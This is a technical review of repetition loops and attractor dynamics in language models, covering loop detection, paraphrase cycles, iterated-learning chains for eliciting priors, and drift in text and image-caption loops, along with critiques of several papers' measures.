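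To predict statement loops, the researchers accumulated a classifier's score from sentence to sentence and raised an alarm when the total stayed high. Across eight models, they detected 64 to 76 per cent of loops before exact repetition began. These alarms came 37 to 51 sentences early on average (about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens). The method raised false alarms in 24 to 34 per cent of normal runs, so some of the early detections were probably due to chance. If only 5 per cent of runs looped, about seven in eight alarms from the 14-billion-parameter model would be false.

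Duan and colleagues also recorded attention, which concentrated on the first tokens and the most recent ones. As repeated text filled the most recent tokens, it received more attention. They argue that this keeps the loop going, but they did not test this by changing the attention. They did try to break loops by inserting a sentence telling the model to conclude. When they inserted it at the early warning, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B finished its reasoning within 4,000 tokens in 88 per cent of statement loops, compared with 80 per cent when they waited for the repetition. This shows that new text can break a loop, whether or not attention sustains it, though a model that finishes its reasoning may still give a wrong answer.

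### Removing the repeated text from attention

In *LoopGuard*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) intervened by deleting some of the keys and values that attention stores for earlier tokens. They found that some attention heads lock onto the recent repeated text during loops.

They give a mathematical reason why this can persist. In the models they study, attention scores depend on the distance between two tokens, not on their absolute positions. If the text and the vectors both repeat every P tokens, the scores repeat too, and the heads attend to the same places in the phrase on every cycle. This argument assumes that the vectors already repeat, so it explains only how a loop can persist. They also suggest that small disturbances die out, but they assume the necessary condition on the Jacobian without measuring it.

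LoopGuard checks the last 256 tokens for low variety, high compressibility and a run of very confident predictions. If at least two of these signs appear and the repetition persists, it deletes the stored keys and values of the repeated text. It keeps those of the first 32 tokens, a sparse sample of the older text and some recent tokens outside the repetition. Most interventions came 800 to 1,300 tokens into the output. Unlike the classifier in *Circular Reasoning*, LoopGuard acts after a loop has begun.

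The test used Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B with greedy decoding, on prompts designed to cause loops. With all keys and values available, 93.5 to 100 per cent of runs looped, compared with 1.3 to 2.7 per cent with LoopGuard. This measure counts only runs that nearly reach the limit of 2,500 tokens, so it misses runs that repeat for a while and then stop. But the share of distinct tokens also rose from about a tenth to a half, too large an increase to come from shorter outputs alone.

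This is good causal evidence that the loops needed access to the repeated text to continue. It doesn't identify the heads responsible, because deleting a key and value removes them for every head in the layer. Runs typically needed three to five interventions, so the model often started repeating itself again, as one would expect if deleting the repeated text broke the loop but left its original cause in place.

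### Greedy decoding, temperature and penalties

Greedy decoding makes a loop hard to leave because it always picks the most probable token, however small its lead. Raising the temperature makes other tokens more likely. Suppose the odds of continuing a phrase are 9 to 1 at every token when the temperature is 1. The model then repeats a 20-token phrase in full 12 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds become 81 to 1 and the model repeats the phrase in full 78 per cent of the time. If self-reinforcement has raised the probability of each token to 0.999, the model repeats the phrase in full 98 per cent of the time even at a temperature of 1.

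Duan and colleagues tested open models at three temperatures. The table gives the percentage of LoopBench problems that led to each type of loop.

| Model | Type of loop | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Statement | 61.4 | 44.9 | 3.9 |
| | Numerical | 30.6 | 17.1 | 14.9 |
| QwQ-32B | Statement | 7.9 | 5.8 | 2.1 |
| | Numerical | 38.1 | 24.3 | 18.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Statement | 33.4 | 13.4 | 9.0 |
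| | Numerical | 19.7 | 27.8 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Statement | 1.4 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| | Numerical | 51.4 | 19.0 | 14.6 |

Models usually looped less at higher temperatures, though Phi-4-reasoning produced more numerical loops. The researchers also let the models choose from more tokens as they raised the temperature, so temperature may not account for the whole effect.

The benchmark may count some correct numerical answers as loops. One problem requires 700 decimal digits of the square root of 99,980,001, which is exactly 9,999. The correct answer therefore ends in 700 zeros, and the benchmark counts more than 500 tokens of repeated digits as a loop.

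Breaking a loop doesn't correct the error that caused it. In a version of the graph task whose training walks sometimes tried wrong branches, the model took an average of 67.4 steps at a temperature of 1, while a perfect learner would take 24.6. Random sampling can also replace one cycle with another. When Mahaut and Franzon used top-p sampling with p below 0.5 to continue natural text, nearly all outputs still contained repetition, but often of a different phrase, so no single cycle was very stable.

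A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. This works against self-reinforcement, but it also penalises names and digits that a text needs to repeat. Duan and colleagues applied a mild penalty in all their tests of open models, and many runs still looped. They did not run the same tests without it, so we can't tell how many loops it prevented.

Pipis and colleagues found that larger reasoning models in a family loop less, while Duan and colleagues report no clear relation between size and looping. Separating the types of loop resolves much of this apparent disagreement. At a temperature of 0.6, statement loops fell from 10.4 to 4.3 per cent between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, but numerical loops rose from 18.9 to 26.4 per cent.

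Closed models also loop, though less often. At their default settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 5 to 7 per cent of LoopBench problems, and the repeated text was almost always digits. Neither model looped on the 2025 competition problems or a sample of graduate-level questions. Both models date from 2025, so these rates may not apply to the newest models.

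## Repeated paraphrasing

In a paraphrase loop, a model rewords a text, then rewords its own version, and so on. The model sees only the latest version, so it can't repeat itself by copying from earlier rounds, as it can when it continues its own text. Even so, the text often begins to alternate between two wordings, largely because the instruction to reword rules out leaving the text as it is.

### Fifteen rounds of rewording

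For *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 English sentences and 300 paragraphs written by people, from sources such as news, reviews and scientific writing. Eight models from the Mistral, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o families paraphrased the sentences for 15 rounds. In each round, the model produced ten candidates at a temperature of 0.6, and the most probable one became the next input.

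One of the sentences was about the filibuster, a tactic for delaying votes in the US Senate. In GPT-4o-mini's seventh version, the filibuster "serves as a safeguard", in the eighth it "acts as a protection", and in the ninth it "serves as a safeguard" again. The ninth version differs from the eighth in five of its 21 words, but its only difference from the seventh is the added word "simple".

To measure this pattern, the researchers define a periodicity score:

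τ = 1 − (1/(M − 2)) × Σ d(T_i, T_(i−2)), summed from i = 3 to M

T_i is the text after round i, M is the number of rounds, and d is the edit distance as a share of the text's length. The score is therefore one minus the average distance between each version and the one two rounds earlier. Here is an invented run of four rounds:

| Round | Text |
|---|---|
| 1 | The large dog slept soundly |
| 2 | The big hound slept deeply |
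| 3 | The large dog slept deeply |
| 4 | The big hound slept soundly |

Round 3 differs from round 1 in one word out of five, and round 4 differs from round 2 by the same amount. Both word-level distances are 0.2, so the score is 0.8.

In English, the scores were 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.71 for Mistral 7B, 0.72 for Llama 3 8B, 0.81 for GPT-4o, 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers also tested four of the models on 400 Chinese sentences and singled out Qwen2.5-72B for its strong cycle in both languages.

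### What the score can and cannot show

A high score doesn't by itself show that a text alternates. A text that never changes scores 1. A text in which one word in ten changes every round, and never changes back, scores 0.8, the same as the dog example. Telling these cases apart also requires the distance between successive versions. In the dog example, this distance averages 0.53, far more than the 0.2 between versions two rounds apart. In the drifting text it is 0.1, less than the distance over two rounds.

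Wang and colleagues also compared every round with every other, which gave much better evidence of alternation than the score. The odd-numbered versions resembled one another, and so did the even-numbered ones, while neighbouring versions differed more.

A score of about 0.8 can also come from two kinds of run. Over 15 rounds, the score is 1 minus the average of 13 distances. If the first five distances are 0.5 and the rest are zero, the run ends in an exact 2-cycle and scores 0.81. If a fifth of the text differs between versions two rounds apart throughout the run, the score is almost the same, but the run never reaches an exact cycle. With GPT-4o-mini, versions two rounds apart differed little after about seven rounds, so the early rounds probably account for part of the shortfall from 1.

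One of the paper's sample paragraphs, about Australia, both alternates and drifts. Its landscapes are "stunning" in odd rounds and "breathtaking" in even ones, and workers' "fair compensation" alternates with "fair pay". The claim that Australia is "the best country in the world" weakens to "one of the most remarkable places on Earth" by round 7, and the original claim does not return in those seven rounds.

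### Why rewording favours two versions

Wang and colleagues explain the cycles by reversibility and self-reinforcement. Reversibility means that the original text is also a valid paraphrase of its paraphrase. Self-reinforcement means that the models keep favouring the same wordings from round to round.

They support this with two kinds of perplexity. Forward perplexity measures how hard it is to predict a version from the one before it, and reverse perplexity measures how hard it is to predict a version from the one after it. Over the rounds, forward perplexity soon fell to a low level, while reverse perplexity started high and fell to about the same level. The ten candidates in each round also became more alike.

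Reversibility alone cannot produce an attractor. If rewording a text twice always returned the same text, every text would be in a 2-cycle or at a fixed point from the start, and no two texts would ever end in the same place. Similarly, the loop h → −h takes 3 to −3 and back, and 3.1 to −3.1 and back, so a small displacement never dies out. For a cycle to attract, other texts must lead into it, which requires some irreversible steps. The perplexities fit a mix of reversible and irreversible steps, since the first paraphrase is hard to undo and later ones are easy to undo.

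A made-up example with a single word shows how repeated paraphrasing can end in a cycle. Suppose a model gives "large" a probability of 0.5, "big" 0.3, "sizeable" 0.15 and "hefty" 0.05, and must choose the most probable word other than the current one. Starting from "hefty", it produces "large" and then "big", and keeps alternating between those two. Every other starting word leads to the same 2-cycle. If the new word must also differ from the one before the current word, the model instead repeats "large", "big" and "sizeable" in that order.

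Wang and colleagues found such a 3-cycle when they also showed the model the previous version and required the new one to differ from both. The single-word loop reproduces this result with fixed probabilities and no memory of earlier rounds, so the result doesn't need the kind of self-reinforcement found in ordinary generation.

### When the model may leave the text alone

If the single-word loop could keep the current word, it would stop at "large". So instructions that allow a model to leave a text unchanged should lead to fixed points more often.

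Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of machine learning papers for ten rounds, telling it to keep any sentence that was already optimal and to avoid unnecessary synonyms. At temperature 0, every abstract came back unchanged at least once, after 2.6 rounds on average. At the default temperature, 94 per cent did. The researchers saw no sign of lasting oscillation.

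The curve they fitted to the edit distances at the default temperature implies a periodicity score above 0.95, so these runs would outscore all six English results listed above even though they have no cycle. The result fits the explanation based on the instruction, but the models and texts differed as well as the prompts. Running both prompts on the same model and texts would separate these causes.

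An abstract that came back unchanged in one round also hadn't necessarily reached a fixed point. At the default temperature, 44 per cent of the abstracts changed in the last round, although nearly all had come back unchanged at some point. Even at temperature 0, four of the 50 changed in the last round after coming back unchanged in an earlier one. A deterministic loop could not do this, so some randomness must have remained in the system.

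### The effect of choosing the likeliest candidate

Passing on the most probable of ten candidates makes a loop much less random than passing on a single sample at the same temperature. If the most probable paraphrase of a text has a 30 per cent chance of being produced by a single sample, it has a 97 per cent chance of appearing among ten samples and so becoming the next input. When Wang and colleagues instead passed on a random candidate, or the least probable one, periodicity fell. The least probable candidates also strayed further from the original meaning.

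Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, ran paraphrase loops without this selection and counted exact repeats. With greedy decoding, most runs soon reached a fixed point or a short cycle. Given "We begin with a prologue", Qwen2.5-7B alternated between that sentence and "We start with a prologue". Llama 3.1 8B, given the same sentence, settled into alternating between "The story commences with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue", and never returned to "we".

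The runs varied far more with random sampling. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's results at a temperature of 0.7, from 150 opening sentences of each kind.

| | Film scripts | Books | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different versions in 50 rounds (mean) | 24.1 | 24.2 | 30.7 |
| Different versions in 500 rounds (mean) | 104.2 | 105.6 | 162.8 |
| Runs with at most three versions in the last 50 rounds | 7.3% | 11.3% | 5.3% |
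| Runs with a new version in the last 50 rounds | 67.3% | 66.0% | 76.0% |

Most runs kept returning to a core of about ten sentences but also kept producing new ones. A stationary distribution estimated from the first half of each run predicted the second half less well than the plain frequencies from the first half did. So even the probabilities had not settled after 500 rounds. When GPT-4o-mini reworded whole paragraphs, exact repeats were uncommon.

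These results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, because a text can alternate strongly without repeating exactly. Suppose a sentence has ten replaceable words, each with two favoured options, and each word switches independently with probability 0.9 in every round. A word matches the one two rounds earlier if it has switched twice or not at all, which happens 82 per cent of the time. All ten words match only 14 per cent of the time. In a paragraph with 50 such words, an exact match would occur about once in 20,000 rounds.

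### Translation and other reversible tasks

Wang and colleagues predicted that other reversible tasks would also lead to 2-cycles, and tested four of them on the paragraphs.

| Task | Periodicity score |
|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 0.80 |
| Simplifying | 0.83 |
| Polishing | 0.86 |
| Switching between informal and formal style | 0.65 |
| Translating between English and Chinese | 0.87 |

Two of these tasks alternate by design. In the translation loop, every second text is in Chinese, and the researchers set the distance between texts in different languages to 1, so neighbouring rounds would count as completely different with any translator. The score of 0.87 shows that a text changes little when it is translated into the other language and back, but not that the model tends to alternate. The style task switches between two prompts, so the loop's state must include the next prompt, which changes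 every round.

Geng and colleagues avoid this problem by counting a translation from English into another language and back as one step. Some of their runs reached a fixed point, while others moved among a few similar sentences. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that repeated translation can also lose facts across 100 rounds.

Simplifying and polishing are fairer tests because they use the same prompt in every round. Their high scores could partly come from texts that barely change, although the comparisons between all rounds did show alternation. According to *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), earlier work found similar behaviour in code, where programs repeatedly rewritten for readability could alternate between a few variants, depending on the prompt.

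A task can sound reversible without producing a cycle. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) had an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model summarise a sentence and then negate its main idea "in an abstract way". Over 50 rounds, the loop kept moving to unrelated sentences, even though negating a plain statement twice gives back the original. Summarising discards details that the next round cannot recover, and there are many abstract ways to negate an idea.

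### Trying to break the cycle

The alternation persisted when Wang and colleagues chose at random among four prompts, switched among four models in another test, or raised the temperature as far as 1.5, although the versions differed more at higher temperatures. The four prompts were a weak test because their instructions to "paraphrase", "rephrase", "rewrite" or "polish" the text are almost the same. A longer prompt with instructions to vary vocabulary and sentence structure lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.67. Even then, the average distance between versions two rounds apart was only 0.33, compared with 0.68 for a direct paraphrase.

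The test with several models is more informative. Switching between models did not disrupt the cycle, as it should have if each model had its own unrelated favourite wordings. The models may instead share preferences because they learned from similar text. The other models' versions also became easier for Llama 3 8B to predict as the rounds went on.

The researchers also tried editing 5 per cent of the text after every round. The score fell from 0.77 to 0.73 when they replaced words with synonyms, to 0.66 when they inserted or deleted words, and to 0.62 when they swapped words. They conclude that small changes in vocabulary cannot move the text out of the basin of attraction. However, the edits can lower the score without weakening the cycle. If the score compares texts after editing, two otherwise identical versions could differ by about 10 per cent because each has its own edits.

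A perturbation test with a single edit to a settled text would show whether the text returns to its old pair of wordings or settles into a new pair. A new pair would still score high, but it would mean the edit had moved the text into another basin.

Kaplanski's *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) shows that perturbation tests can easily mislead. In a loop where each output replaces the previous text, a passage that the experimenter substitutes for the output becomes the next state. With this method, nearly all runs of GPT-4o-mini appeared to switch to a different end state. When the model saw the passage for one round but its own output remained the state, only 12 to 32 per cent switched. Random sampling can also separate runs. In a loop that kept adding to its text, about 35 per cent of pairs of undisturbed runs ended in different groups of texts, so a perturbation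 test needs such pairs for comparison.

### What alternation says about internal representations

Wang and colleagues recorded texts and probabilities but no activations, so their evidence is about the models' outputs. It supports the claim that late in a run, each of the two wordings makes the other highly probable. The loop also preserves much of the content. Similarity to the original, measured with sentence embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning), fell in the first round and then changed little for most models. So different texts don't all end up in the same cycle, whereas almost every starting value in the loop −2 tanh(h) does.

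Each round is a separate call to the model, which computes its activations afresh from the latest text, so only the text passes from one round to the next. The alternation is a property of the whole loop, including the instruction to reword and the choice of candidate, and does not show that the model's hidden states have two attractors. Chytas and Singh claim more than the experiment measured when they describe these attractors as formed in a model's "output layer".

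We also can't tell from the texts how the model represents meaning. A model could produce the same 2-cycle by extracting the meaning and expressing it afresh each time, or by replacing individual words and leaving the rest alone. Wang and colleagues observe that after the first round the models mostly replaced words and phrases with synonyms, which makes word replacement at least plausible.

Sentence embeddings can even hide the alternation. Tacheny also asked the DeepSeek model to make a sentence about music slightly more fluent in each round, tracked 50 rounds with embeddings, and reports convergence to a stable region without oscillation. But the published texts alternate between bridging "cultural divides" and transcending "cultural boundaries" from round 3 to round 13, and again from round 18 to round 24. The two phrases mean nearly the same, so their embeddings are close together. The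 meaning settled, at least roughly, while part of the wording kept alternating. The experiment used only one starting sentence, so it can't show whether different starts move closer together, as they would under a contraction.

*PADBen* (2025), a benchmark for tools that detect AI-written text, compares the average last-layer hidden states of Qwen3-4B for versions of a text after one to ten paraphrases. But the model produces these states while reading finished texts, so they will alternate whenever the wording does. *Identity as Attractor* (2026) examines whether seven paraphrases of one document have similar hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B, but doesn't feed any of them back into the model.

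A more direct experiment would record activations while a model paraphrases each of the two versions in a settled cycle. If a middle layer represents their shared meaning separately from their wording, swapping the part of the activations that represents meaning between two different texts should change the next paraphrase's subject but not its style. That would be evidence about the model's representations, but the experiment would need only a single paraphrase, not a loop.

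## Chains of retelling and what they say about a model's prior

Repeated paraphrasing preserves much of a text's meaning, but repeated retelling, translation or description can lose nearly all of it. Tellers may fill the gaps with material of their own. In experiments described in his 1932 book *Remembering*, the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people pass stories along a chain from memory, and the stories drifted toward what the tellers already expected. A theorem from 2007 gives conditions under which the end of such a chain reveals the tellers' prior, the probabilities they give to possible answers before they see any evidence. Language models meet these conditions only some of the time.

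### The theorem

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, studied iterated learning. Each learner sees some data d, forms a hypothesis h about what produced them, and produces new data for the next learner. The learners follow Bayes' rule:

P(h|d) ∝ P(d|h) P(h)

P(h) is the prior, P(d|h) is the probability of the data if h is true, and P(h|d), the posterior, is the probability of h after the learner has seen the data. Each learner samples a hypothesis from the posterior, then draws new data from P(d|h). According to the theorem, the probability that a learner picks h approaches P(h) as the chain gets longer, whatever data the first learner saw.

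To see why, suppose one learner's hypothesis already follows the prior. The hypothesis and its data then have the joint probability P(d|h)P(h). The next learner sees only the data and draws a new hypothesis from P(h|d), the distribution of hypotheses among pairs containing those data. The joint probability doesn't change, so the new hypothesis also follows the prior. The prior is therefore the chain's stationary distribution, and the chain converges to it if it can get from any hypothesis to any other. Statisticians use the same alternation, called Gibbs sampling, to draw from distributions they cannot sample directly.

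Take two hypotheses, A and B, with priors of 0.8 and 0.2. Each learner passes on a single clue, which points to the learner's own hypothesis 75 per cent of the time. A clue for A raises the probability of A to 0.923, and a clue for B lowers it to 0.571. If the last learner chose A, the next one chooses A with probability

0.75 × 0.923 + 0.25 × 0.571 = 0.835

If the last learner chose B, the weights swap and the result is 0.659. Writing p for the present probability of A, the next value is

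0.835p + 0.659(1 − p) = 0.659 + 0.176p

This is a contraction that settles at 0.80, the prior probability of A. In a chain that starts at B, the probability of A is 0, then 0.659, 0.775 and 0.796. Each step multiplies the start's influence by 0.176, so three steps remove more than 99 per cent of it. If the clue were right 99 per cent of the time, the chain would still settle at 0.80, but it would need more than 80 steps to remove as much of the start's influence. With a perfect clue, the chain would never leave its first hypothesis.

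The result depends on how learners choose a hypothesis. A learner who always takes the most likely one picks A even after a clue for B, because A still has a probability of 0.571. The chain then always gives A, which overstates a prior of 0.8. If the clue is right 90 per cent of the time, a clue for B lowers the probability of A to 0.31, so this kind of learner believes every clue and the chain spends half its time at each hypothesis. Griffiths and Kalish show that the end state then doesn't depend on how strongly the prior favours A. The table gives the long-run probability of A for both levels of clue accuracy, including for learners who sample at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the odds.

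| How each learner chooses | Clue right 75% of the time | Clue right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from the posterior | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Samples at temperature 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Takes the likeliest hypothesis | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The theorem also assumes that learners know how reliable the data are. If they sample from their posterior but think a clue is right 90 per cent of the time when it is right only 75 per cent of the time, the chain settles at 0.71.

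### Eliciting priors from GPT-4

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, put GPT-4 in the learner's place. In one task they gave the model a man's current age and asked it to predict his lifespan. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan and used it in the next prompt. For each task they ran 100 chains of 12 steps at a temperature of 1.

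The researchers estimated that predictions of lifespans settled after two steps, cake baking times after three and film earnings after eleven. The chains had only 12 steps, which left little time to confirm that the film predictions had settled. The most common predictions matched those from earlier chains of human participants, although the researchers had to compare published plots by eye. The distributions differed most for the reigns of pharaohs, which people tend to overestimate and GPT-4 predicted more accurately.

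Their most useful check was on causal judgments. In chains about proteins that switch a gene on or off, they elicited a prior for how strongly the protein and background causes act. They then asked GPT-4 new questions outside the chain and tested how well different priors predicted its answers. For proteins that switch the gene on, the elicited prior's predictions correlated at 0.86 with the answers, compared with 0.85 for a uniform prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely. For proteins that switch it off, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the elicited prior's typical error was slightly larger, at 0.27 compared with 0.26. The elicited prior may therefore reflect something that GPT-4 also uses outside the chains, but its advantage over the uniform prior was small.

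They also elicited dates for future events, with medians of 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars. Each prompt gave the year of an earlier stage, such as human-level AI, and they drew the year for the next prompt uniformly between 2024 and GPT-4's prediction. This procedure can produce a plausible date even if the model has no prior over the event's date. If the model always answered "ten years after the first stage", the median would settle at about 2043 whatever the starting year. That median would depend on the assumed gap between the stages and the experimenters' choice of 2024.

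Zhu and Griffiths's main assumption is that language models behave approximately like Bayesian learners that sample from a posterior. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), Ren and colleagues proved in 2024 that the theorem carries over to language models if learning from a prompt approximates Bayesian inference. The proof does not establish whether a particular model meets that condition on a particular task.

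### A false prior for coins

In another task, GPT-4 was given the results of ten coin flips and predicted the number of heads in 100 more. A simulated coin with the predicted bias then produced the ten flips for the next round. Over many rounds, the predictions gradually moved toward 0 or 100 heads. If the resulting distribution of predictions is GPT-4's prior, then under that prior most coins are almost completely biased.

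Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer a simpler explanation. Suppose the model just copies the proportion it sees, so that after 7 heads in 10 flips it predicts 70 in 100. Ten flips of a coin with a 70 per cent chance of heads might give 8 heads, and the model would then predict 80. The proportion wanders until it reaches all heads or all tails, and it stays there because every later flip gives the same result. Every chain therefore ends at an extreme, with no prior involved. The probability of ending at all heads equals the starting proportion of heads, so a chain that starts with 7 heads in 10 ends there 70 per cent of the time.

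To detect this, Cui and Yu varied the start and compared the end states of six models. GPT-4o-mini's end states depended on the start, as copying predicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku gave predictions centred on one half from every start, and Llama 3.1 70B gave mostly low ones. GPT-4o always ended at all heads, because it avoided predicting zero heads and so could never get stuck at all tails. Gemma 2 2B did the opposite. Although GPT-4o's result was the same from every start, Cui and Yu do not take it as evidence of a belief that coins always land heads. Their test can therefore expose a false prior, but passing it doesn't establish a real one, since the "ten years after" rule would also pass.

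In the lifespan task, all six models ended with similar predictions whatever age they started from. None of them copied the age they were given, which would have meant predicting that a man dies at his current age.

Cui and Yu didn't test GPT-4, so its coin result could still reflect a prior. But Zhu and Griffiths started their chains from coins with a 30, 50 or 70 per cent chance of heads, and copying from those starts would also split the chains evenly between the extremes. Comparing the end states of the three groups would help to tell a prior from copying.

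### The telephone game

In most retelling experiments, a model transforms a text instead of estimating a number. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave six models 20 human-written texts with an instruction to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. At each step, the model received only the instruction and the previous output. They ran every combination five times for 50 steps and measured the texts' toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

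For each property they fitted a straight line:

final value = I + s × initial value

If |s| is below 1, repeating this relation converges to I/(1 − s), which they call the attractor's position. They call 1 − s its strength. For example, if the length after 50 steps is 300 + 0.4 × the initial length, a text of 1,000 characters ends at 700, one of 200 ends at 380, and one of 500 stays the same length. The position is therefore 500, and the strength is 0.6 because the 50 steps remove 60 per cent of a text's initial distance from 500.

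Every combination had an attractor by this definition, but the definition is easy to satisfy. If the final texts had random lengths unrelated to their starts, s would be close to 0 and the strength close to 1, even though no run had settled. A single line also allows only one fixed point, so in the two Llama 3 models, where the positivity scores split into two groups, the calculated position could fall between the groups, where there were few texts.

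Attraction was strongest when the models continued the text and weakest when they rephrased it. This is partly because a continuation need not contain the text it continues, so most of the original can disappear at the first step. Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to near zero. Texts got shorter with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B and longer with GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral 8x7B.

In Llama 3 8B, a higher temperature strengthened attraction when the model rephrased texts or took inspiration from them, but not when it continued them. Training models to follow instructions also moved some attractors. The instruction-trained versions of Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B drifted toward shorter and more difficult texts than their base versions did. If these end states reflect a prior, that prior includes preferences the models acquired after their initial training on text.

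### Facts lost in translation

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* measures the loss of individual facts. Models translated English texts of 100 to 200 words into another language and back 100 times, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged how much of the original information remained. In one run with Llama 3.1 8B and Thai, the original news item said that a lorry driver was fined after a load of slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a car worth £50,000. By round 10, a bus was fined after a large rock came loose from it. By round 50, the bus was receiving compensation after an explosion, and by round 100, a small car was receiving the compensation. The figure of 50,000 remained throughout, but the currency changed from pounds to dollars.

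The factual score fell faster when chains passed through more distant languages. On news articles, its average decline was 4.5 times as steep through Thai as through French with Llama, and 5.4 times as steep with Mistral 7B. Chains that mixed models and passed through several languages kept 5 to 8 per cent of the facts after ten rounds, and 4 per cent after 100. The researchers conclude that more complex chains lose more, but each round in these chains contained three or five translations instead of two, so part of the difference may come from the extra translations.

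Temperature had a large effect. When Llama translated through French at a temperature near zero, the factual score dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level. At a temperature of 1, the score was still falling after 100 rounds. A prompt that forbade adding, omitting or changing details also reduced the loss.

Small random errors are enough to explain a steady decline, because a model without access to the original cannot restore a lost fact. If each fact has a 98 per cent chance of surviving a round, only about 13 per cent survive 100 rounds. Near zero temperature, the text presumably reaches a fixed point, after which no more facts are lost.

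Neither pattern is evidence of a prior. The stable texts still contain most of the facts from their original articles, so different articles lead to different end states. The decline at higher temperatures shows that texts moved away from their originals, but not that they moved toward anything in particular. A story about a car, a rock and an explosion is hardly more typical of the news than the story it replaced. If a prior were shaping the texts, those from unrelated articles should become more alike, but the factual score can't detect this because it compares each text only with its own original.

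*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) separates some possible causes of loss in chains of agents that leave notes for their successors. After eight agents, a chain had progressed only about as far as a single agent had after four lives in the same simulated world. Most of the loss arose because each agent wrote its note from the previous note. The limit on the note's length explained only part of the loss, and changing the agent did not cause it. When the writer could also read the full record, a note of the same kind recovered most of what had been lost. This is another example of the effect of input re-injection, and it means that a chain can lose content even when each message has room for more of it.

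### Pictures and captions

In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to LLaVA, a model that describes pictures. LLaVA's description of each picture became the prompt for the next. They ran this loop for 100 rounds from each of 100 varied prompts at seven LLaVA temperatures, for a total of 700 runs.

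One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents before a military action. The pictures turned into people reading in a library, then into a luxurious room decorated in red. The researchers sorted the final captions of all runs into 12 groups, including lighthouses, cathedrals, cities at night and palatial interiors, and called the results "visual elevator music".

Temperature changed how much the captions varied, but hardly affected how far they moved from the original prompt. Their cosine distance from it levelled off at about 0.85 at low temperatures and 0.87 at high ones. The distance between successive captions steadied after about 20 rounds, at around 0.13 at low temperatures and 0.22 at high ones.

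A steady distance between captions means that the captions kept changing. Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer towards the generic* reports that in runs of up to 1,000 rounds, the pictures became consistent after about 100 rounds but sometimes switched suddenly to another motif several hundred rounds later. The motifs are therefore better described as states that the loop rarely leaves than as permanent ones.

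The paper's claim that all runs produced "nearly identical" pictures is also too strong. Some of the 12 groups are very broad, such as landscapes and animals with dramatic lighting, and the clustering method would sort any collection of captions into groups. A more direct test would measure whether captions from different starts had moved closer together.

Across combinations of four image generators and four captioning models, the captioner accounted for 13.6 per cent of the variation in the distance between successive captions and the generator for 0.2 per cent. This could mean that most of the content is lost when a picture is turned into a short text. But the measure compares captions, so differences in the captioners' writing styles would affect it even if the pictures changed by the same amount with every captioner.

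An earlier experiment shows why similarity is a poor guide to what survives. *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) started similar loops from photographs of people, trains, toilets and other subjects. From the tenth generation onward, fewer than 40 per cent of the toilet runs still showed a toilet, yet this category was the most stable by the similarity measures. Both results could be explained if the pictures still showed bathrooms, but without toilets. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) reports that the similarity between successive pictures was mostly above 0.75 from the second round, and gives this as the reason for running only one round in its main experiments. In Hintze and colleagues' loop, most of the drift happened after the first round.

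Hintze attributes the motifs to bias in the training data, since people photograph some things far more than others. The theorem suggests testing this by comparing how common a motif is among the end states with how common it is among the training pictures. If the captioner and the generator both sampled from the same joint distribution of pictures and captions, the loop would be a Gibbs sampler, and each motif would turn up about as often as it does in that distribution. But two separately trained models may not share a joint distribution, and image generators commonly run with settings that favour typical pictures over a fair sample. If lighthouses, for example, are much more common among the end states, the loop is exaggerating the bias in the data, much as learners who choose the most likely hypothesis exaggerate their prior.

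### Separating a prior from the prompt

A model told to preserve a text has a different task from the learners in the theorem, who each infer what produced the data and then generate new data. The model's prior might put most of the probability on political news, yet the model could still rephrase a story about knitting faithfully at every step. Like the chain with a perfect clue, this chain would never leave its starting point, so it could not reveal the prior.

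Instructions that give the model more freedom reveal more of its prior, but they also influence where the chain ends. Perez and colleagues found that continuing texts or taking inspiration from them led to more positive end states than rephrasing them did. If the end states measured only the models' prior for positivity, all three tasks should have produced equally positive ones. Rewording each instruction gave similar results, so the kind of task seems to matter more than its exact wording. Perez and colleagues avoid assuming that language models have priors in the way people do, and treat the end states simply as fixed points.

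*Lost Before Translation* (2026) keeps the instruction the same throughout each chain, so any pattern must come from repeating one process rather than from changes in the instruction. The instruction is still part of that process, though, and its effect can be seen only by comparing chains that use different instructions.

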